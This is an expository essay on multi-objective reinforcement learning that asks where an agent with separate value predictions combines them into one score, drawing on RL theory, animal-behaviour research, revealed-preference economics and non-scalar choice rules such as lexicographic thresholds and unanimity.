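# Where scalarization happens when an agent with many value predictors must choose one action

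## Many value predictors, one action

An agent that needs several things can keep a separate prediction for each. An animal might predict how much food a place will yield, how much water, and how safe it will be there. A walking robot might predict how well it will hold its speed and, separately, how well it will place its feet. Each must still choose one action at a time, usually by combining each option's predictions into a single number, a step called scalarization, and taking the option with the highest number. People often object that the separate predictions make no difference, because choosing already ranks every option on one scale. The strength of this objection varies between agents and depends largely on where in the agent scalarization happens.

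### Rewards, predictions and errors

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), introduces the basic terms in its opening chapter. At each moment the agent observes the state of its surroundings and acts, and the environment returns a reward, a single number for how good or bad the immediate result was. A value is a prediction of the total reward still to come. A bare stretch of path has a low reward but a high value if it leads to a berry patch.

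The classical theory requires reward to be a single number. In the chapter on *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto describe a vat of bacteria whose controller takes in a list of sensor readings and sets both a temperature and a stirring rate, but they add that rewards "are always single numbers". This rests on their reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected running total of one such signal.

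The same chapter has the formulas. The total that the agent tries to make large is the return,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the next reward and $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value of a state is the average return that follows from it under a given policy, $V(s) = E[G_t \mid S_t = s]$. The Q-value does the same for an action: $Q(s,a) = E[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$ is the average return if the agent takes $a$ now and follows the policy afterwards. An agent with good Q-values can choose by taking the action with the highest one.

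Agents learn values by correcting them. The correction starts from the prediction error,

$$\delta = R + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

which is the reward that just arrived plus the value of the new state $s'$, less what the agent had predicted in the old state $s$. The part before the minus sign is the learning target. Sutton and Barto's example, in the chapter on *Temporal-Difference Learning*, is a commuter who leaves the office at six and expects a 30-minute trip. Five minutes later the commuter reaches the car, notices rain, and now expects 35 minutes more. If minutes play the part of reward and later minutes count in full, the error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10. A commuter who corrects by half the error raises the office estimate to 35 straight away, long before getting home.

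Many agents have two separate parts, a critic that predicts value and a policy that proposes or selects actions. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard arrangement, in which one prediction error, $\delta$, trains both. The critic moves its prediction by a fraction of $\delta$. The policy shifts its parameters $\theta$ by $\eta\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a|s)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, so a positive error makes the action just taken more likely and a negative error makes it less likely. In the policy update, $\delta$ estimates the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is how much better the action was than the agent's usual behavior in that state.

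Outcomes often come late, so an agent must work out which earlier action, or which of its internal parts, deserves the credit or blame. This is the problem of credit assignment. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Minsky's 1961 work and separate two versions. Temporal credit assignment concerns actions. For example, an animal that falls ill at dusk has to work out whether the water it drank at noon or the berries it ate at three made it ill. Structural credit assignment concerns the learner's internal parts. For an agent with one predictor for food and another for safety, this includes deciding which predictor to correct.

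A common rule for temporal credit, which Murphy gives under the name of generalized advantage estimation, hands each action a fading share of the errors that follow it:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\lambda$, again between 0 and 1, sets how fast the share fades. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.5$, an action gets an eighth of an error that occurs three steps later. The share depends only on recency, so the berries get more of the blame than the water, whichever was at fault.

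### An animal with three options

Most of this machinery doesn't need the reward to be one number. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) changes the definition of the problem in only one way, by having the environment return a list of rewards, one for each objective. Each item on the list is a component. An agent that predicts the components separately is a vector-valued evaluator, since it gives each option a list of numbers. To rank the options, it can apply a scalarization function, which turns a list into one number. The simplest is a weighted sum, in which the weights set how much each component counts.

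Suppose an animal can spend the day at a field, at a stream or in its burrow, and predicts food, water and safety for each. It makes one trip a day and always ends the day in the same place, so its condition does not affect what happens afterwards. Its weights on food, water and safety, in that order, depend on whether it is hungry, thirsty or frightened.

| Option | Food | Water | Safety | Hungry (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Thirsty (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | Frightened (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) |
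|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Stream | 2 | 7 | 4 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Burrow | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 7.2 |

When the animal is hungry, the total for the field is 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.6. With the same nine predictions, it goes to the field when hungry, goes to the stream when thirsty and stays in the burrow when frightened.

Now take a second animal that has had the same experiences but stores only the hungry totals: 5.6, 3.4 and 1.8. On a hungry day it behaves just like the first animal. On a thirsty day it lacks the information to choose. Suppose the field had a pond in it and scored (6, 8, 2). The field's hungry total would still be 5.6, but its thirsty total would be 6.4, and a thirsty animal should go there instead of to the stream. The second animal would store the same three numbers with or without the pond, so no rule that uses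 only those numbers can give the right answer in both cases.

The second animal could get around this by treating its thirst as part of the state and learning new totals for thirsty days. But it would have to visit the field, the stream and the burrow while thirsty, perhaps many times, before those totals were useful. If it eventually learns totals for all three conditions, and knows the weights behind them, it can solve for food, water and safety (three equations, three unknowns). It has then become a vector-valued evaluator, though less directly.

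*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) makes the point more generally. An agent with vector rewards can act on its present goal while it learns about goals it may have later, but an agent that observes only a scalar cannot "readily" do that, though it can do so less directly.

### Four places to combine

The first animal combined its predictions at the last possible moment. Designers of artificial agents have at least four places to choose from:

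1. The reward. The components merge into $r = \sum_i w_i r_i$, or some other function of them, before anything learns from them. According to *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is how designers specify many control tasks, with one number covering task progress, control cost and smoothness.
2. The critic's learning target. The agent receives the rewards separately but trains one critic on one number, $\sum_i w_i r_i + \gamma V(s')$. With fixed weights the critic learns just what it would from a merged reward, though an agent that keeps records of its experience could recompute the old targets with new weights. In the robot controller of *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025), by contrast, the critic has a separate output, target and prediction error for each component.
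3. The policy update. The critics stay separate, but the policy learns from one combined advantage, $A = \sum_i w_i A_i$. In *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (2026), a robot that moves objects without grasping them learns this way from three groups of rewards. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) has one critic each for walking, for moving the arm and for the timing of footfalls, and the training algorithm adds up their advantages after putting them on a common footing.
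4. The selection of an action. The learned Q-values stay separate until the agent has to act, and it then takes the action with the highest $S(Q_1, \dots, Q_n)$, where $S$ is the scalarization function. The first animal works like this.

Scalarization is early when it happens before or during learning, at the reward, the critic's target or the policy update. It is late when the agent combines learned predictions to select an action. Some papers draw this distinction differently. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "early scalarization" with "late-stage weighting", both of which happen during learning. An agent can also combine in more than one place, for instance by summing the errors that train its policy while keeping its value predictions separate for choosing actions.

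Where scalarization happens can affect training even when the weights stay the same. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of training a language model on several rewards at once, such as the accuracy of an answer and its length. Both methods sample a group of answers to the same question and normalize the scores by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its spread. The first merges the rewards and then normalizes the result, while the second normalizes each reward separately and then merges them. Jiang and colleagues prove that the first method's learning signals have an average squared size at least as large as the second's, and that the two sizes are equal only if the separate signals are perfectly positively correlated. This is because normalizing last always restores the full spread, whereas separately normalized signals that disagree partly cancel when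 added.

### Byrnes's question and Smith's answer

*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, argues that AI safety researchers should look at agents with several objectives. Their own agent balanced performance on a toy problem against safety, using a rule that magnifies losses more than gains. In a 2021 online forum comment on the paper, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, raised the main question, which is whether all of this could also be called "single-objective RL with a more complicated objective". If the agent computes a vector of values $V$ and then applies a scalarization function $S$, he reasoned, one could call it an ordinary agent whose objective is $S(V)$.

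Ben Smith replied that the label was a matter of semantics, but he did not accept Byrnes's version of it. The team's technical work combines the objectives during action selection, not during learning. Smith would have accepted the description if they had combined the objectives in the reward.

For a weighted sum with fixed weights, the mathematics is on Byrnes's side. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so for any given policy

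$$\sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s,a) = Q_w(s,a),$$

where $Q_w$ is the Q-value of an ordinary agent that receives the single reward $\sum_i w_i r_i$. A hungry animal that combines at the moment of choice and a hungry animal that combined at the reward both arrive at 5.6, 3.4 and 1.8, and both go to the field. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) includes the general result, that designers can always rewrite a weighted sum of rewards as one ordinary reward function and so gain nothing in theory from keeping the rewards apart. In practice the separate rewards often do better, on that account, because people find them easier to specify.

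So where scalarization happens cannot by itself support Smith's answer. Early and late scalarization lead to the same choices if the weights never change, the rule is a weighted sum, and the agent has learned its values accurately. Smith's rule magnifies losses, so it is not a weighted sum. Another participant in the thread pointed out that applying such a rule to each reward as it arrives produces different behaviour from applying it to the Q-values. Applying it to each reward makes the agent more cautious, because a bad moment cannot average out against good ones before the rule is applied.

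In the same comment, Byrnes gives two reasons for liking separate predictions, and thinks that a single objective function, however complicated, could provide neither benefit. A person can inspect the vector $V$ to see why an option scored well, and can change $S$ on the fly. Byrnes suspects that brains do something similar to the latter, so that a plan that involves eating gains points when one is hungry and loses them when one is nauseous. Ambadkar and colleagues add a third claimed benefit, better credit assignment when the components conflict. The first two benefits require the agent to keep the separate predictions after learning, but better credit assignment requires them only during learning, so an agent could in principle get that benefit and then discard the components.

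None of the three benefits concerns which option the agent chooses, and for that choice Byrnes's $S(V)$ looks hard to avoid. Smith suggested one way to avoid it in his reply. Perhaps the brain has no single combining mechanism, and the choice is just whichever output wins in a particular context, by a process that may differ between moving a limb, talking and forming a long-term plan. Such a brain would have no identifiable place where $S$ is computed, and $S(V)$ would at most describe the pattern of its choices from outside.

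## Does choosing one action imply a single scale?

Smith's suggestion that the brain may have no single place where it combines everything runs against an old argument about bodies. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. A body can do only one thing at a time.
2. So the things it could do next compete for it.
3. Settling a competition takes a comparison.
4. Comparing things as different as a meal and a drink takes one scale on which both have a place.

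If all four steps hold, any agent that acts already values its options on one scale, and its separate predictions of food, water and safety are only inputs to that valuation. Most of the problems are in the last two steps, though the first is also weaker than it looks.

### Reflexes, rats and bacteria

In *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims* (2014), the philosopher David Spurrett finds versions of this conclusion in biology, psychology, economics and neuroscience, where people usually call the single scale a common currency. The physiologist Charles Sherrington described the anatomy behind it in 1906. Nerve routes from many parts of the body end on the same motor nerve, which he called the final common path, and the muscle responds to that nerve alone.

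Sherrington demonstrated competition for a shared path in dogs whose spinal cord he had cut at the neck, so that the brain could not intervene. When he stimulated the skin of the shoulder, the hind leg on that side scratched. When he applied a potentially damaging stimulus to the foot, the same leg bent and stayed bent. Both movements use the muscle that flexes the hip. When he applied both stimuli, the scratching stopped even though the shoulder stimulus continued, and it resumed once he stopped stimulating the foot. He saw no movement halfway between the two, which would have been useless for both scratching and escaping harm. Sherrington also concluded that signals from different sense organs cannot differ basically in kind if they all have to share one path, which comes close to a common currency claim.

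In 1975 the animal behavior researchers McFarland and Sibly extended the idea from a muscle to a whole animal, calling it the behavioural final common path. According to Spurrett's summary in *Time and the Decider*, they place an animal's possible activities in an abstract space, ordered by which activity displaces which. That ordering produces indifference curves, which join combinations that the animal ranks equally. Outside cues and internal needs, the causes of behavior, form a second space. Since the ranking should take in every relevant need and cue, McFarland and Sibly concluded that it must happen at "a point of convergence" in the animal's motivational system.

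The biologists McNamara and Houston argued in 1986 that anyone who explains behavior by its evolutionary advantage has to find a common currency for the costs and benefits of different actions. Ten years later Shizgal and Conover let rats choose between sugar solution and electrical brain stimulation, which rats will work for, and sometimes made one of the options a bundle of both. The rats made fine trade-offs between the two rewards and valued a bundle at roughly the sum of its parts. From this Shizgal and Conover made the bolder claim that an animal able to trade rewards off like this must value everything on offer along "a single, common dimension".

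Byrnes has defended the same conclusion in online replies to readers. A person deciding between the couch and the gym ends up doing one of them, so the brain has to weigh the considerations somehow. Byrnes thinks a single reward signal would do this and has not heard of another solution that makes sense. He applies the same argument to bacteria. A swimming bacterium moves in a straight line and occasionally tumbles into a new direction, less often when its surroundings are getting better. Byrnes suspects that to seek food and avoid toxins at once, it has to combine the two measurements into one overall rating of its surroundings. He presents this as speculation and asks whether anyone can think of another way.

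The view is still current. Amitai Shenhav, who studies decision-making and cognitive control, proposed in a talk that there is most likely only one objective function (Sensorimotor AI, *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis*, 2026).

### Scales that describe and scales that decide

These authors are talking about two kinds of scale, which Spurrett calls ultimate and proximal currencies. An ultimate currency is part of the description of an agent, and is any single ranking of options that at least roughly fits the agent's behavior. A proximal currency is a connected set of states inside the agent that carry information about the values of its options, and that the agent uses to choose what to do. A chess program that gives each position a score and plays toward the best one has a proximal currency. McNamara and Houston were writing about an ultimate currency, evolutionary fitness, and Shizgal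 and Conover were writing about a proximal one.

Rats will work for sweeteners with no food value, so whatever scale a rat chooses by, it is not fitness. Fitness can also describe an animal's behavior well without the animal representing it. In many bird species, parents lay close to the number of eggs that would maximize their offspring over a lifetime, but Spurrett sees little reason to think that anyone could change the number by rewarding or punishing an individual bird.

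Spurrett's best example is *Pleurobranchaea*, a giant sea slug. It eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but it does not eat its own eggs while it lays them. During laying, it releases a hormone that inhibits the movement of its mouth. Laying therefore suppresses eating without the slug giving its eggs a low score or comparing options, though an observer might think it ranks its offspring above a meal.

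So a competition can end without a comparison, which means the third step of the argument need not hold. Sherrington's dogs may be another case. A touch on the foot too weak to bend the leg more than slightly was often enough to stop vigorous scratching, which looks more like an override than a weighing of strengths. Giving signals from the foot more weight could also explain this, but with enough freedom to set the weights afterward, one could explain any outcome that way.

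Overrides can make an animal miss benefits, however. A slug that lays its eggs next to something nutritious misses the meal because the hormone stops it from eating, an example of the forgone benefits described in *Affording Affordances* (Spurrett, 2018). A rat that trades sugar against brain stimulation does better, and a system of internal values is a good general way to make such trade-offs. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) argues only that internal values *could* make action selection efficient, while Shizgal and Conover make the stronger claim that they are necessary.

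That paper also responds to the view that overrides could run a whole animal. Suppose an animal has separate modes for foraging, defending its territory and mating, and only one is active at a time. It still has to choose within a mode. Brooding herring gulls, for example, prefer some eggs to others based on size, shape, position, color and visual texture. The animal also has to decide when to change modes, and if it stops foraging at a bad time, it loses food or perhaps its life. Internal values would help with both decisions. They also require less than critics of internal representation suppose, because the animal only has to add a value to the signals that already control a movement and needs no detailed model of the world.

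Byrnes's bacterium can now get an answer. Let $F$ be the concentration of food around it and $T$ the concentration of toxin, and give it two sensors that act separately on the same swimming machinery. The food sensor triggers more tumbles when food is falling, and the toxin sensor triggers more when toxin is rising. If the effects are proportional and the changes are small, the total rate of tumbling is

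$$b - k_F \frac{dF}{dt} + k_T \frac{dT}{dt} = b - \frac{d}{dt}\left(k_F F - k_T T\right),$$

where $b$ is the rate in unchanging water and $k_F$ and $k_T$ are the strengths of the two effects. The right-hand side is Byrnes's description: the bacterium tumbles less when an overall rating, $k_F F - k_T T$, is going up. The left-hand side is the mechanism, and nothing in it computes the rating. The two influences first meet in the tumbling itself.

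The tumbling rate combines both measurements, so Byrnes could reply that it is the single number he had in mind. But the tumbling rate is the behavior that the rating was supposed to explain. In a second design, any rise in toxin causes a tumble at once, and food sets the tumbling rate only when toxin is steady or falling. This bacterium seeks food and avoids toxins, but no fixed rate of exchange between the two fits its behavior, because no gain in food, however large, makes up for even a slight rise in toxin. It will also swim away from plentiful food because of that slight rise, so it has the same sort of disadvantage as the slug. Byrnes's argument is a good reason to build a bacterium with a single scale, but it doesn't show that every working bacterium must have one.

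### One body, several contests

The first step, that a body does one thing at a time, is easy to doubt because people can walk and chew gum at the same time. Spurrett mentions the usual reply, which is to count "walking and chewing", "walking and not chewing" and "chewing and not walking" as three different behaviors, so that the body does only one of them at a time. But this makes the step true by definition, and it multiplies the options. Ten activities that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, and we need not suppose that an animal rates all of them.

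Choosing one action may not require a single scale. If the value of a combination is the value of what the legs do plus the value of what the jaw does, then choosing the best leg movement and the best jaw movement separately always gives the best combination. Leg movements never have to be compared with jaw movements. This fails when one activity changes the value of another, as when running makes it harder to drink. Those choices have to be made together, but that doesn't require a single comparison for the whole body.

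The range of muscles involved in a conflict depends on the movement. Eye movements are the simple case, because six muscles move each eye and it cannot look left and right at once. Limb movements are more complicated. In *Time and the Decider*, Spurrett points out that some ways of taking off one's glasses use the left elbow and others don't, so the set of muscles that a goal competes for isn't fixed in advance. He borrows from the psychologist C. R. Gallistel the idea of a lattice of control, in which the level where a conflict must be resolved varies from case to case.

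McFarland and Sibly's point of convergence would also cause delay, because it would have to receive information about every need, drawback and opportunity before the animal moved. Signals take time to cross a nervous system, so an animal that waited for all of them would visibly hesitate. Spurrett gives the example of having to wait for a whole-body decision about whether to wave hello while walking. He prefers the neuroscientist Paul Cisek's affordance competition hypothesis, on which the brain prepares several partly specified actions in parallel. These actions compete while the brain is still working out their details, and it can launch one before the details are complete. On this view, estimates of value are spread widely through the brain, since any local competition between actions may depend on them, and no single moment has to count as the decision of the whole animal.

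Byrnes's example holds up better against this than the waving example does. A person can't spend the same half hour both on the couch and at the gym, and has plenty of time to decide between them. For large, slow choices like that, the first two steps of the argument look sound. It would still be a mistake to assume that the same central ranking also determines finer choices, such as which hand picks up the gym bag.

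### How little one choice proves

When we can't inspect an agent's mechanism, we can't tell from a single choice whether the agent uses a single scale, because any choice maximizes a score that assigns 1 to the chosen option and 0 to every other option.

Watching a whole policy does not help by itself. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000, when they were studying how to infer an agent's reward from its behavior, that a constant reward makes every policy optimal. If each step pays $c$ whatever the agent does, and $\gamma$ is below 1, every action in every state has the same value:

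$$Q(s,a) = c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

No action beats any other, so every policy is optimal. A scale without ties is just as easy to build. For any rule that assigns one action to each state, we can set the reward to 1 when the agent follows the rule and 0 when it departs from it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always following the rule is worth 10 and departing from it once is worth 9, so the rule is the only optimal policy. The same construction works for a foraging rat and for a robot that drives into a wall all day. Both maximize some reward, but we can't infer from that how either one chooses its actions.

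The claim that choosing one action implies a single scale is substantive only when the same scale has to fit many choices. Revealed-preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson began in 1938, deals with this case. Spurrett notes that Samuelson wanted a theory of consumer behavior with no trace of the old psychological idea of utility, so he worked from choices alone.

Suppose an agent takes one option from each of several menus, and we draw an arrow from $x$ to $y$ whenever it takes $x$ from a menu that also held $y$. With finitely many options, some ranking without ties explains every choice if and only if no path of arrows returns to its starting point. If such a ranking exists, every arrow points from a higher option to a lower one, so no path can return to its start. Conversely, if no path does, some option has no arrow pointing at it. We can put that option first, remove it,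 and repeat until none remain. The resulting ranking fits all the choices.

The test is informative when there are enough menus. Three options make three pairs, and six of the eight ways to choose from those pairs fit a ranking. Ten options make 45 pairs and about 35 trillion ways to choose, of which only about 3.6 million, or one in ten million, fit a ranking. If an agent's choices on all 45 pairs fit a ranking, that is very unlikely to be luck.

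An observer also has to decide what counts as the same option. The animal with separate predictions for food, water and safety chooses the field over the stream on a day when it is hungry, and the stream over the field on a day when it is thirsty. Its choices form a loop if the observer pools the two days, but each day has its own ranking if the observer treats them separately. Separating them is fair because the animal's condition has changed, but separating options whenever a loop appears would make the test uninformative. If "the field when the stream is the alternative" and "the field when the burrow is the alternative" count as different options, no loop can ever form, and the test is as uninformative as the score of 1 and 0.

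An agent can fail the test and still have an internal scale. Laboratory animals often behave as if a reward loses value in inverse proportion to its delay. Suppose an animal values a reward at its size divided by one plus the delay in minutes, and can have five pellets in ten minutes or eight pellets in twelve. At the start, the larger reward is worth 8/13, or 0.62, and the smaller 5/11, or 0.45. Ten minutes later, the larger is worth 8/3, or 2.7, and the smaller 5, so the animal switches to the smaller. It used one formula and one scale throughout, but no fixed ranking of the two rewards fits both choices. According to Spurrett, economists mostly call this inconsistent, since someone who can predict the switch can exploit the animal, while behavioral psychologists who can predict its rates of response from one formula are content to call it consistent reward-seeking.

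Passing the test, then, is evidence of an ultimate currency. Concluding that there is also a proximal one takes a further inference, like Shizgal and Conover's judgment that an internal scale best explained their rats' choices. The inference is reasonable for the bundles, because overrides and fixed priorities do not readily lead an animal to value two rewards together at about the sum of their separate values. It may not extend to other kinds of choice. Spurrett suspects that behavior may look most like the work of a single scale in experiments that force a choice between strictly exclusive options, with cues and delays to mark the time. Brain recordings might settle whether the scale exists, at least for choices like these.

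### When every option loses to another

The fourth step, from comparison to a single scale, can fail even in an agent that compares its options carefully every time. Here are three options, each with its predictions:

| Option | Food | Water | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the agent chooses between two options by comparing them on food, water and safety and taking whichever is better on more of the three. It takes A over B because A has more food and is safer. It takes B over C because B has more food and more water. It takes C over A because C has more water and is safer, so its choices form a cycle.

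No scale that gives each option one fixed number can reproduce the agent's choices. It would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which would put A above itself. A weighted sum with equal weights ties all three options at 6. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the totals are 2.2, 2.1 and 1.7, which match the agent's choices of A over B and B over C but put A above C, where the agent chooses C.

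The agent can always choose one of two actions without putting food, water and safety on a single scale. It compares the actions on each component separately and counts how many components each action wins, so it never needs to know how much food is worth how much water. The count is a number, but it describes a pair of actions. Action A can get two points against B and one against C, so the count doesn't give A a single value of its own.

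When all three options are available, the rule alone doesn't settle the choice, because each option loses to another. Suppose the agent considers them one at a time, keeping the better of the last winner and the newcomer. If it considers A, then B, then C, it keeps A over B and then drops A for C. Whatever the order, it ends with the option it considers last. With a fixed scale and no ties, the order would not affect the final choice. Byrnes thinks vertebrates make many decisions by this kind of one-at-a-time comparison.

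The example shows that the step is not logically necessary, but it is not evidence that any animal chooses by majority. The rule also ignores how much better one option is than another, so an agent using it would give up an enormous meal for a sip more water and a trace more safety. Economists would add that a trader could drain such an agent of its money by selling it a series of swaps, each of which it prefers to the last. These faults are reasons for a designer to avoid the rule, or for natural selection to have weeded it out, but they don't follow from the fact that a body can do only one thing at a time.

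That fact does mean that something must end the deliberation, such as a deadline, a rule against reconsidering, or a muscle that has already begun to contract. Otherwise the majority chooser keeps dropping A for C, C for B and B for A, and never eats. Spurrett's *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* treats a more general claim as common ground among philosophers: information about the world is no use to an organism unless something also sets priorities among its possible actions. Internal values are one way of setting them.

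Even if an agent does use a single scale, the argument doesn't show how long that scale has existed. On a hungry day, the animal that combines its nine predictions afresh and the animal that stored only the totals both set off for the field. The argument fits both because it concerns only the moment of action, and the combining could have happened a second earlier or before the animal learned anything.

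## Ways to choose without computing a single score

A majority count chooses between two actions without scoring either, but it is a bad way for an animal to decide what to do. Economists, roboticists and philosophers have proposed better rules. In the earlier example, the animal's predictions of food, water and safety are (8, 1, 3) for the field, (2, 7, 4) for the stream and (0, 0, 9) for the burrow. With these predictions, different rules send the animal to different places. Some of the rules also produce patterns of choice that no single score could produce.

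### Priorities and thresholds

An agent can rank its components by importance and use a lower one only to break ties in the higher ones. Economists call this a lexicographic rule, because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. If safety comes first, the animal stays in the burrow regardless of food or water. Exact ties between finely graded predictions are rare, so the top component usually determines the choice.

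Thresholds let the lower components matter more often. The definition in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) caps each Q-value,

$$\hat{Q}_i(s,a) = \min(\tau_i,\, Q_i(s,a)),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the least acceptable value for component $i$, and then compares the capped values in order of priority. Suppose safety comes first with a threshold of 4, and food comes second. The capped safety values are 3 for the field and 4 for both the stream and the burrow. The field drops out, and the stream beats the burrow on food, 2 to 0.

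No amount of food makes up for too little safety. A field at (800, 1, 3) would still lose to the stream, while a field at (8, 1, 4) would beat it. Smith and colleagues found that on a toy problem called BreakableBottles, an agent with a flexible trade-off between safety and performance reached a solution faster than an agent with a threshold. Thresholds also cause trouble in tasks with many steps, because the equation that ordinary Q-learning relies on does not apply to them (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024, *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*).

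*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) uses a tolerance instead. The agent learns a separate Q-function for each component. To act, it finds the highest value of $Q_1$ and keeps every action whose $Q_1$ value is within $\tau$ of it. It filters the remaining actions in the same way by $Q_2$, then by each later Q-function, and picks at random from those left. Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent learns the best policy under the priority order if $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. They concede that a designer generally can't know that gap in advance.

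With a wide tolerance, the rule can make choices that no fixed score can reproduce. Take $\tau = 5$ and the order safety, food, water. The safety filter keeps the stream and the burrow, the food filter keeps both, and the water filter leaves only the stream. Now suppose the burrow floods, leaving only the field and the stream. The best safety value is now 4, so both places pass the safety filter, and the food filter keeps only the field. Losing the burrow, which the animal wasn't going to choose anyway, moves it from the stream to the field. No fixed score can rank the stream above the field before the flood and below it afterward.

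The same tolerance makes the animal's choices between pairs of places form a loop. It chooses the field over the stream, the stream over the burrow, and the burrow over the field. The economists Manzini and Mariotti study rules that choose between two options using the first criterion on which the options differ by more than a fixed amount, and work out which patterns of choice such rules can produce.

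A strict priority order never produces loops, but there may still be no score that reproduces it. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no real-valued score can reproduce a strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, over two quantities that vary continuously. Suppose some score $u(s, f)$ did, with safety $s$ ahead of food $f$. For each level of safety, $u(s, 1)$ is greater than $u(s, 0)$, so the gap between them contains a fraction. Gaps for different levels of safety can't overlap, because the safer option always scores higher whatever the food. Each level of safety would therefore have its own fraction, which is impossible because there are uncountably many levels of safety and only countably many fractions.

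The proof requires a continuum of options, and an animal or a robot has only finitely many. Any complete ordering of finitely many options can be represented by a score, such as the number of options ranked below each one. If safety and food each have 1,000 levels, from 0 to 999, then 1000 × safety + food reproduces the priority order exactly. So Debreu's theorem does not show that any physical agent makes choices that a score could not reproduce.

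Choosing by checklist can also give the same choices as maximizing a score. Suppose the animal checks, in order, whether each place has safety of at least 4, food of at least 2 and water of at least 5. When comparing two places, it takes the one that gets a yes on the first question where their answers differ. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the field gets 010, the stream 111 and the burrow 100. Read as binary numbers, these are 2, 7 and 4, and the animal always takes the place with the higher number. *A million answers to twenty questions* (Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) shows that choosing by checklist is nearly equivalent to maximizing a utility. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million kinds of option.

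For strict priorities, thresholds and checklists, the common objection is right about the animal's choices but wrong about its mechanism. One of Skalse and colleagues' algorithms does the reverse. It learns a policy that respects strict priorities, but each update combines the objectives into one weighted sum. The weight on a high-priority objective rises whenever the policy falls too far below the level it had reached on that objective.

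### Unanimity

Under another rule, the animal keeps its current option unless a new one is better on at least one component and worse on none, so it never has to weigh one component against another. Leaving the field would mean less food, leaving the stream would mean less water, and leaving the burrow would mean less safety. The animal therefore stays where it is, and its choice depends on where it started.

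In the online essay *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth describes such an agent as a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. In his example, one member likes pepperoni on pizza and the other likes mushrooms. The committee will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, but it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. Wentworth argues that a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, provided that the preferences contain no loops.

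Economists have a general form of this, the multi-utility representation. It replaces the single score with a set $U$ of scores and counts $x$ as at least as good as $y$ only when every score in the set agrees:

$$x \succsim y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad u(x) \ge u(y) \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

Robert Aumann began the study of this kind of preference under risk in 1962, by dropping the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of options. In 2004 Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved the corresponding theorem for lotteries, which are options that give each outcome with a known probability. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility except completeness, then there is a set $U$ such that the agent counts lottery $p$ as at least as good as lottery $q$ exactly when

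$$\sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \ge \sum_x q(x)\,u(x) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

A coin toss between the field and the stream has average scores of 5 for food, 4 for water and 3.5 for safety. An animal in the burrow would reject it because its average safety is too low.

The animal can refuse to move between the field and the stream without valuing them equally. Suppose new growth raises the field to (9, 2, 4). The animal prefers the improved field to the old one because it is better on every component. But it still won't leave the stream for the improved field, which has less water, or the improved field for the stream, which has less food. If the animal used a single score and the old field tied with the stream, it would prefer the improved field to the stream.

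This insensitivity to small improvements is characteristic of incomplete preferences, and philosophers call the relation between the field and the stream a preferential gap. Elliott Thornley gives a human example in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with an extra dollar, whereas someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar.

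A single score with a penalty for moving could also keep the animal at the stream, but the penalty would stop it from making very small improvements. Under unanimity, the animal accepts any improvement, however small, that makes no other component worse, and refuses an 800-unit food bonus if taking it would mean slightly less water.

An agent that moves only when a new option is better on every component will rarely move. If the option has an independent 50% chance of being better on each component, the chance that it is better on all of them is one in eight for three components and about one in a million for twenty. Smith and colleagues list this kind of inaction among the open problems for agents with several objectives, but they also suggest that it may be a good time for the agent to ask a person what to do.

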